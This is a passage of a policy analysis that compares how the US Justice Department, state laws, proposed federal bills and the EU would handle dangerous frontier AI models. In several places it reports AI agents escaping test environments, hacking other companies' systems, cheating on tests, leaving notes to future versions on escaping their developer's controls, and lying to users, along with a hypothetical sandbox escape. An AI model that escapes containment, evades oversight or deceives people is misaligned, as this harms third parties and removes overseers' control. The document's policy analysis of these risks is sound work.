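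The Accord had no deadlines at first. On 3 December, after meeting the White House's Super Intelligence Force, the six companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They are also to announce by then how they will introduce technical controls. The White House said these should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for the controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

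These steps are useful, and an outside auditor might notice a danger that managers had ignored. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and receive the first report a year later without missing a deadline.

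President Trump has called the Accord "morally binding", according to Stan. It is not legally binding, so the department cannot sue a company for breaking it. Prosecutors or the FTC might have a case if the company lied about keeping its promises, but a company that openly withdrew would risk only bad publicity and the administration's anger.

The Super Intelligence Force has also told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior by their products. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies. This directive would not cover the hypothetical model, which has done nothing its developer did not want. The technical controls in the Accord might also miss the model, since they are meant to catch models that get into systems unexpectedly.

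Another voluntary program covers the software flaws that AI models find. According to CGTN, a June 2026 executive order directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a clearinghouse where companies can work with the government to find and fix these flaws.

### California's and New York's safety laws

The developer in the hypothetical case broke no federal law, but if it operates in California, it probably has to tell the state. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

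These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. The office could therefore learn about the virus test within a few months and could then pass the summary to the federal government.

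The office cannot inspect the developer or order it to stop using the model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but a company that writes a sensible framework, follows it and files its reports has complied, even if its model is dangerous. The summaries are exempt from public records requests.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition mostly covers incidents in which someone is hurt, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the Hugging Face intrusion did not qualify, because nobody was injured and the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to deceive their developer.

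New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has similar rules but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Legislators originally passed a stronger bill, which would have set a safety standard by banning the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

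Both laws use the same computing threshold as Biden's order. The threshold is easy to measure, but it will exclude a growing number of dangerous models as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing power. Congress could also preempt both laws, and the department already has a unit that looks for state AI laws to challenge.

### Suits by state attorneys general

State attorneys general have moved faster against OpenAI than the department has publicly. Within two weeks of OpenAI disclosing the Hugging Face intrusion, 15 of them told the company to preserve every record of it, including any notes an agent had left "for future versions of itself" on escaping OpenAI's controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*).

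On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI separately in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, so resistance to the administration's hands-off policy comes from both parties.

Most of the claims rest on consumer protection law and concern harm to children, bad medical advice and false statements about safety. The states also accuse OpenAI of creating AI models that hacked into other companies and lied to users, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Arizona ties the hacking to consumer law by alleging that OpenAI deceived the public when it failed to secure its test environments and hid the resulting incidents. Arkansas adds claims of negligence, defective design and public nuisance.

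Besides money, some of the states are asking judges to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Florida, which sued in June, asked a court in late September to stop OpenAI and Sam Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails, as Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reported.

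A judge who granted such an order would have to do much of a regulator's work, deciding what counts as alignment, which tests prove it and who should run them. The judge would probably hear from expert witnesses who disagreed. OpenAI could argue that no state court should control research in California that affects the whole country. The order would also bind only OpenAI, not its rivals.

The states are more likely to change OpenAI's behavior through a settlement. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by nearly every state by agreeing to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI says it has already built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

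States can bring public nuisance claims that the department mostly cannot, because state courts do not need Congress's permission to hear them. But state courts can interpret nuisance law narrowly. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product.

None of the consumer claims fits the hypothetical developer well. It has not sold or advertised the model, so it has misled no customers about it.

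### Staff and expertise

Congress could give the department all six missing functions, but the department would then need people to carry them out, and its recent losses make that harder. Reuters reported in July 2025 that 69 of the roughly 110 lawyers in the Federal Programs Branch, which defends the government's policies in court, had left or announced plans to leave since the 2024 election. Figures that Senator Mark Warner obtained later that year showed nearly a quarter of FBI agents working on immigration enforcement.

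These figures are more than a year old and do not measure the department's expertise in AI. The department has skilled computer crime investigators, but judging whether a model can help design a virus takes biologists and machine learning engineers. Most federal pay scales stop at around $200,000 a year, far less than a leading developer pays an experienced engineer.

The department can also close a specialist team quickly. In April 2025 Blanche disbanded its National Cryptocurrency Enforcement Team by memo. A later Attorney General could end the SI Task Force just as quickly, since no statute requires it to exist.

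### Direction from the White House

After the Watergate scandal of the 1970s, administrations of both parties adopted policies that limited White House contact with the department about particular cases, but Congress never made those limits law. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court said that the president has exclusive authority over the department's investigations and prosecutions and may discuss them with the Attorney General.

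President Trump has used that authority openly. In September 2025 he publicly urged Bondi to act against several political opponents, including former FBI director James Comey. A grand jury indicted Comey five days later. A judge dismissed the case in November because the prosecutor who obtained the indictment did not lawfully hold her post.

A dispute in the Antitrust Division involved the technology industry more directly. The department sued in January 2025 to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise from buying Juniper Networks, a rival maker of networking equipment, and settled in June. The next month it fired two of Gail Slater's deputies. One of them, Roger Alford, later said that senior officials had let well-connected lobbyists influence the settlement. The department said it had fired both for insubordination.

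The White House openly sets the department's priorities on AI, as it did with state AI laws, and an elected president is entitled to do so. The danger is in decisions about individual companies. If the department asked a court to shut down one developer's model and left a rival's similar model alone, the public would have little way to tell whether the reason was safety or politics.

A court order would provide some protection, because a judge would have to see evidence before stopping the model, but nobody reviews a decision not to act against a dangerous model.

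### The case against a new overseer

The administration does not regard most of these gaps as a problem. When the White House unveiled the Accord, Vice President Vance praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The Executive Office of the President's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress rely on existing agencies and industry standards instead of creating a new rulemaking body for AI. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, called "unnecessary regulation" the biggest threat to American innovation (CGTN).

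Supporters of this view argue that developers already have strong legal and commercial reasons to be careful. A company whose model hurts people can be sued, lose customers and see its share price fall. The developer also knows far more about its model than any official, so it may be better to let it choose its own precautions and pay for its mistakes.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell accepted that liability works better than regulation when companies know more about the risks than regulators do. But he argued that liability works badly when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims might never be able to sue.

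Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so spending up to that much to remove the risk would be worthwhile. But the company can lose no more than the $50 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. Fear of lawsuits alone would not persuade it to spend more than that. Liability is therefore a good answer to ordinary harms, such as bad advice from a chatbot, but not to the virus in the hypothetical case.

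Another objection is that early rules would be wrong. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a fair example, because it measures the size of a training run, not how dangerous the resulting model is. A detailed safety test could become just as outdated, and developers might train their models to pass it without making them safer. These problems support the warning by Scott Kupor, of the Super Intelligence Force, against rules based on what officials know today. But the objection is weaker against mandatory reporting, because officials need to know what developers are finding to write better rules later.

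Critics also warn of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. Between 1950 and 1974, the Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic airlines and approved none. An AI licensing agency could similarly shut out smaller developers if it set requirements that only the largest could afford.

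Voluntary audits carry a similar risk because companies choose and pay their own auditors. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. No one inspects the auditors that AI companies are to hire by 31 December.

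## Proposed AI regulators compared with the Justice Department

Members of Congress from both parties have proposed giving a federal agency some of the powers the Justice Department lacks. None of their bills had become law by early December 2026, and any that have not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse. Most of the sponsors agree that developers should have to tell outsiders about dangerous models, but they disagree about who should be able to stop a model and how much proof that should require.

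### Compulsory testing by the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a program for testing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. One reason to choose the department is that its national laboratories design nuclear weapons and run some of the world's fastest computers, so they already employ scientists who can work with secrets.

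Developers would have to take part in the program and give the Department of Energy whatever it needed for it, which could include a model's code, training data and weights. A company that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The duty would begin when a company took steps to start training, so the department could examine a model that its developer never meant to release.

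But the Energy Department could not stop a participating developer from releasing a model that did badly in the tests, because the ban on release applies only to companies that fail to take part. The senators intended the program mainly to collect evidence for a later law. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress, and the program would end after seven years.

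The bill does not mention state laws or the Attorney General. It does not name anyone to collect the fines, so the department would probably have to sue for them. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted that the bill provides no new money and called the demand for information, with its penalty, "a de facto regulatory scheme".

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, large developers would publish safety frameworks and hire private auditors to check them, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the auditors. The Institute for Law & AI noted that the draft authorized $100 million a year for the center. The 269-page draft also covered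 jobs, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

Developers would also report accidents to the center and could owe $1 million for each violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which reported industry objections to the audits. The draft would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A House Democratic commission on AI opposed it within hours.

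On 23 July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It became the main AI safety bill before Congress, although it was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules, and a developer's duties would grow with its size.

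| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; send Commerce summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months |
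| Very large | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

The verifiers would judge a developer's precautions acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in one of several listed ways. These include help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control.

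Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far because it licenses expert verifiers instead of fixing technical standards in law. Verifiers can change their methods faster than Congress can amend a statute. The bill is less flexible about which models it covers, because Commerce could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

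The bill also appears to set no penalty for a very large developer that responds to a bad report by honestly saying it will do very little to fix the problems. The developer would have to tell its verifier and Commerce how it planned to respond, and it would owe up to $1 million a day if it failed to answer. If the developer planned to do very little, Commerce's only remedy would be an emergency order.

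The bill's 72-hour reporting rule would have been stricter than OpenAI's practice in the Medicare case, where the company took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about a breach it had recorded. If the breach had counted as a loss of control and OpenAI had told Commerce after 29 days, it would have missed the deadline by 26 days and owed up to $26 million. Services Australia still might not have heard sooner, because the bill requires developers to report to Commerce, not to the victim.

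### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict work on a model, including its use inside the company, if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so the risk would have to exist now, but the disaster might not have to be close. The Secretary could probably act against a model that can guide an amateur through making a deadly virus, even if nobody was known to be trying to make one.

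The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this in an emergency. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and rule. A provisional order would expire after 45 days at most. To keep the model switched off after that, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written reasons. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed if there were new findings.

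No court could review the provisional order until there was a final one, except on constitutional claims. A company could therefore lose the use of a model for six weeks before a judge examined the evidence. A federal court in Washington could then overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Judges applying that standard often defer to an agency on technical questions.

Commerce would depend on the department to enforce these orders. The Attorney General could sue for up to $10 million a day and for an injunction, which the judge would have to grant if the developer had violated the order or was about to. Anyone who willfully defied an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The orders would largely solve the problem of proving criminal intent, because an executive who had read an order to switch off a model could not plausibly claim to have left it running by accident.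 The Attorney General could also read the verifiers' full reports on request, without a subpoena or any suspicion of a crime.

The bill would also bar every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could therefore no longer attempt a public nuisance suit over such a model, but could still sue for fraud.

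### Homeland Security and the Senate talks

A different bipartisan group introduced a bill in July that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of causing "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The sponsors cited the Hugging Face intrusion. Officials could show that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe more easily than they could show that a catastrophe is imminent. But many useful models might meet that test, since a model that finds security flaws for a bank could also find them for a thief.

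The Senate has no bill, but some senators made progress toward a deal. In early September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said that a measure from Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, was the only one with a chance before 2027. The senators were considering a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Negotiators also wanted Washington to be able to block unsafe models, and their draft would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

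The duty of care would have moved part of the burden of proof from the government to the developer, a bigger change than any reporting rule. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, private evaluators would check developers' models and have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon,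 a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

The judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from not blocking the model. A judge could still consider that harm, but a company's lawyers would emphasize the factors Congress had listed.

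The evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Commerce could never set standards for the evaluators or decide what makes a model safe. The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It would stop any other federal agency or official, including the Attorney General, from suspending a model.

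Hashim argues that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. This is plausible because the draft would close off state courts and public nuisance suits, but little would be lost in practice if most of those suits would fail anyway. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI systems that carry out AI research.

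Anthropic had proposed something stronger in its June *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes that plan as a testing system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed. OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, gave evaluators no power to block a release. Anthropic's June framework also proposed only "surgical" limits on state law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. After the criticism in October, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

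The table sets three of the proposals beside what the department can do now.

| | The department today | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | Congress, mostly in general laws | Congress; Energy recommends more | Commerce | Congress; Commerce cannot set safety standards |
| What the government learns | What investigators demand in a particular case | Whatever Energy needs for its tests, including weights | Incidents within 72 hours, audits and regular risk summaries | Imminent risks that evaluators find, within 72 hours |
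| Who tests | Nobody | Energy | Licensed private verifiers | Private evaluators without a license |
| Who can stop a model | A judge | Nobody, if the developer takes part | The Commerce Secretary | A judge, at Commerce's request |
| On what proof | Usually that someone broke a law | That the developer did not take part | A present or impending catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk |
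| Penalties | Depend on the law | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million and prison for defying an emergency order | Contempt of court for defying a judge's order |
| State laws | The department challenges some | No change | Overrides rules for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides similar rules and bars states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
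| The Attorney General's part | Investigates, sues and prosecutes | None stated | Sues for penalties and prosecutes defiance | Would normally represent Commerce in court |

### After the election

The sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in January, when Democrats take control. Before the election, House Democrats were preparing to create a select committee on AI with subpoena power if they won the chamber, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

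Such a committee could demand a developer's test results without suspecting a crime, as long as it was gathering information for possible legislation. It could publish what it found, which prosecutors usually cannot, but it could not order the developer to act on the results. If a company defied a subpoena, the House would normally ask the US attorney in Washington to prosecute, and the department has often declined such requests.

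### The EU's AI Office

The European Union already has a regulator for general-purpose AI models, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. It oversees these models under the AI Act of 2024. Developers of these models have had legal duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has it if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Under a voluntary code that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, developers should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days.

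The European Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, even if the violation was only negligent. For a developer with sales of $40 billion, 3% is $1.2 billion. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of $1 million a day would take more than three years to reach that amount. The developer can appeal to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

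The Commission, like the US government, does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. A developer assesses its own model but has to keep records that officials can inspect later.

By mid-October 2026 the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Officials could ask these questions without suspecting a crime or waiting for a victim to complain.

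The cases may still be difficult, because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover the escapes. This argument is strong for the unreleased research model in the Hugging Face intrusion, but weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. Congress could avoid the problem by expressly covering internal use, as the FRONTIER Act does.

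### Boeing and the aviation regulator

The history of Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a regulator and the department can deal with the same company and both fail. The FAA certified the airplane in March 2017 after delegating much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, as the law allowed. The airplane's new flight-control software could push the nose down based on a reading from a single faulty sensor.

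A separate FAA group decided how much training pilots needed. The Boeing pilots who dealt with that group did not tell it that the software could operate at much lower speeds than the group had been told, so it left the software out of its training report. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each airplane if the airline's pilots needed simulator training.

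A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA warned pilots about the problem but let the airplane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346. China grounded the airplane the next day. The FAA followed on 13 March and kept the MAX grounded for 20 months.

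In January 2021 the department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA. Boeing signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, made up of $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a $243.6 million criminal penalty. The department did not require an independent monitor. It prosecuted one employee, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

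On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to end, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The FAA grounded 171 similar airplanes the next day and soon limited how many MAXs Boeing could build. In May the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce a program to prevent and detect fraud. The finding did not concern the missing bolts that had let the panel come loose.

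Boeing then agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024, partly because of how the department planned to choose the monitor. In May 2025, under a new administration, the department agreed not to prosecute. Boeing promised to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the families, and to hire a compliance consultant instead of a monitor. O'Connor dismissed the case that November. He criticized the agreement for failing to secure enough accountability but said he could not block it.

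The FAA had the power to ground the airplane and an alarming estimate of the danger, but it did not do so until after a second crash. An AI regulator could make the same mistake, especially if it relied on developers' staff to do its testing. However, the FAA acted within days of the second crash, while the Justice Department took almost two years to bring a charge and almost five more to finish the case.

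The department's case against Boeing also depended on the FAA, because the charge was deceiving a regulator, not building a dangerous airplane. If no agency had been entitled to the truth about the airplane's software, prosecutors might have had no crime to charge. For the same reason, they may have no crime to charge today if an AI developer hides a dangerous test result.

### One escape under three systems

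Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent's hacking skills. On Monday, staff find that the agent got out of its test environment over the weekend and broke into a payroll company's servers. They cut the connection. Nobody has been hurt, but the staff do not know how the agent got out, and managers want to restart the test on Thursday.

The department may not know about the escape by Thursday. If the payroll company calls the FBI, agents can start investigating that afternoon, and prosecutors can subpoena the logs within days. They will probably find that nobody intended the break-in. They cannot make the managers delay restarting the test, but they can warn them that restarting it is reckless, and the warning would be useful evidence if the agent escaped again.

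Congress could create an agency that licenses hacking tests and requires license holders to use a secure test environment, keep full logs and report any escape on the day they discover it. A developer that discovered an escape on Monday would have to call the agency that day. Officials could suspend its license that afternoon by showing only that it no longer met the license conditions, without having to show a crime or an imminent catastrophe. If the managers restarted the test anyway, the Justice Department would have a simple case against them.

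The licensing agency could also make mistakes. Its engineers might accept a poor explanation because they did not understand the test environment, as FAA staff accepted Boeing's account of its software. Or they might block the test for months over a flaw that the developer fixed in an hour. That delay could do harm if the test was meant to find security flaws before criminals did.

Under a court-order system like the one in Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to go to a judge before Thursday, probably represented by Justice Department lawyers. It would need evidence that restarting the test posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. One break-in at a payroll company would fall far short of that threshold, so the test would probably restart. If the agent had been shutting down hospital computers in several states, a judge could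 issue an order within hours. A court-order system therefore works best when the danger is already obvious, but by then the developer would probably want to stop anyway.

### The case for each approach

Supporters of a new regulator say that companies cannot safely set their own rules. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits and the preservation of stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act would require the audits, but it would only partly meet the demand for government standards, because developers would choose their own risk thresholds within Commerce's rules. It would not preserve stronger state laws.

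The case for stronger enforcement alone is that Congress could fill the worst gaps without creating an agency. It could criminalize recklessly letting an AI agent into someone else's computer, require developers to keep logs, and protect engineers who report danger. Developers could still release models without permission, and the government would act only against those that broke the law. This approach suits visible harms that a company can afford to compensate. It does little about hidden dangers, because prosecutors would still rely on someone to report them.

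In a mixed system, a regulator would collect information and set a few duties, and the department would sue or prosecute companies that broke them. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach, as did the arrangement that governed Boeing. The main risk is that prosecutors will assume the regulator has examined the product, while the regulator assumes that fear of prosecution keeps the company honest.

### Expertise and cost

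If Congress funded it, a regulator would have a clear advantage in expertise, because it could employ people who tested models every week, while prosecutors have to find experts for each case. But Anthropic conceded in its June framework that the discipline of evaluating advanced AI is "young", and the Institute for Security and Technology said that most of what OpenAI's proposed system would need does not exist yet.

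The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would not pay for much expertise. Its text supports the complaint in the title of an essay on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The bill creates an Under Secretary but authorizes no budget, and its fees would cover only the cost of registering developers. The June draft's $100 million a year was a more serious proposal.

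That amount would be small for the industry. Suppose Congress collected it from five developers that each spent $10 billion on AI over three years, the minimum for the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Together they would spend about $16.7 billion a year on AI, and the fee would be 0.6% of that. Audits and delayed releases would cost them more than the fee.

Stronger enforcement alone would cost taxpayers the least in a year with few cases, although a single large investigation can occupy prosecutors and experts for several years. A system that combines enforcement with a regulator must fund both, but its prosecutors could start with the regulator's records and would have fewer facts to reconstruct.

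### Speed and due process

A new regulator takes a long time to set up but can act quickly afterwards. The EU began enforcing its rules on general-purpose models two years after passing its AI law. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could stop a model in a day, but only once Commerce had written its main rules. Commerce would have just 180 days to write them, which looks optimistic given how long CISA has taken over its rule on reporting cyber incidents.

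That speed would weaken companies' legal protection. In a criminal case, the department must prove its charge before a company is punished, but a Commerce Secretary could switch off a company's best model and justify the decision afterward. A mistaken order could drive away a small developer's customers, even if the Secretary withdrew it after a month.

But waiting for proof also puts other people at risk. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, finding out would be worth 45 days of lost sales. A fair compromise would be to let officials stop a model at once but require them to defend the order before a judge within a week or two. The FRONTIER Act's ban on early court review goes further than an emergency requires.

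In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud through its own judges, because the defendant had a right to a jury. An AI regulator that fined companies directly might lose a similar case. The FRONTIER Act's mixed system reduces this risk by requiring the Attorney General or a state attorney general to sue for penalties in court.

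### Capture and political control

A specialized regulator is easier for an industry to capture, because its officials deal with the same few companies every day and may hope to work for them. The private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act could also be captured, because each developer would choose its own verifier, which might fear losing a client. Commerce could revoke a lenient verifier's license, but only if its staff noticed the leniency. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for willful misconduct. That protection would encourage experts to become verifiers but remove one reason to do the work carefully.

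The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act tried to avoid burdening small companies. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, says the bill's thresholds let "smaller innovators" concentrate on building. The thresholds also reduce the danger that the largest developers will use the rules to keep competitors out.

Prosecutors handle many industries, so they are unlikely to be captured by any one industry. They are much more exposed to pressure from the White House, but so is the Commerce Department. The president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary as easily as the Attorney General, and the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary overrule the Under Secretary who has the technical staff. A bipartisan commission might not be much better protected, since President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the FTC in 2025. The EU also faces pressure from the White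 House, because the Trump administration has threatened tariffs over European technology rules.

Anthropic's experience explains why a developer might fear a strong regulator. The California judge who ruled for the company barred the administration from enforcing its measures against it, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that, after losing in Washington, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that companies could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A company in that position has good reason to want a judge to check a cabinet secretary's power over it.

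The FRONTIER Act has some protection against abuse. The Secretary would have to publish each final order and notify Congress within three days of any emergency order, so outsiders could ask why one company's model was off the market and a rival's similar model was not. The bill does not require the Secretary to explain a decision not to act against a dangerous model. Prosecutors never have to give written reasons for not acting either, but Congress could require the Secretary to do so when a verifier has reported an imminent catastrophic risk.
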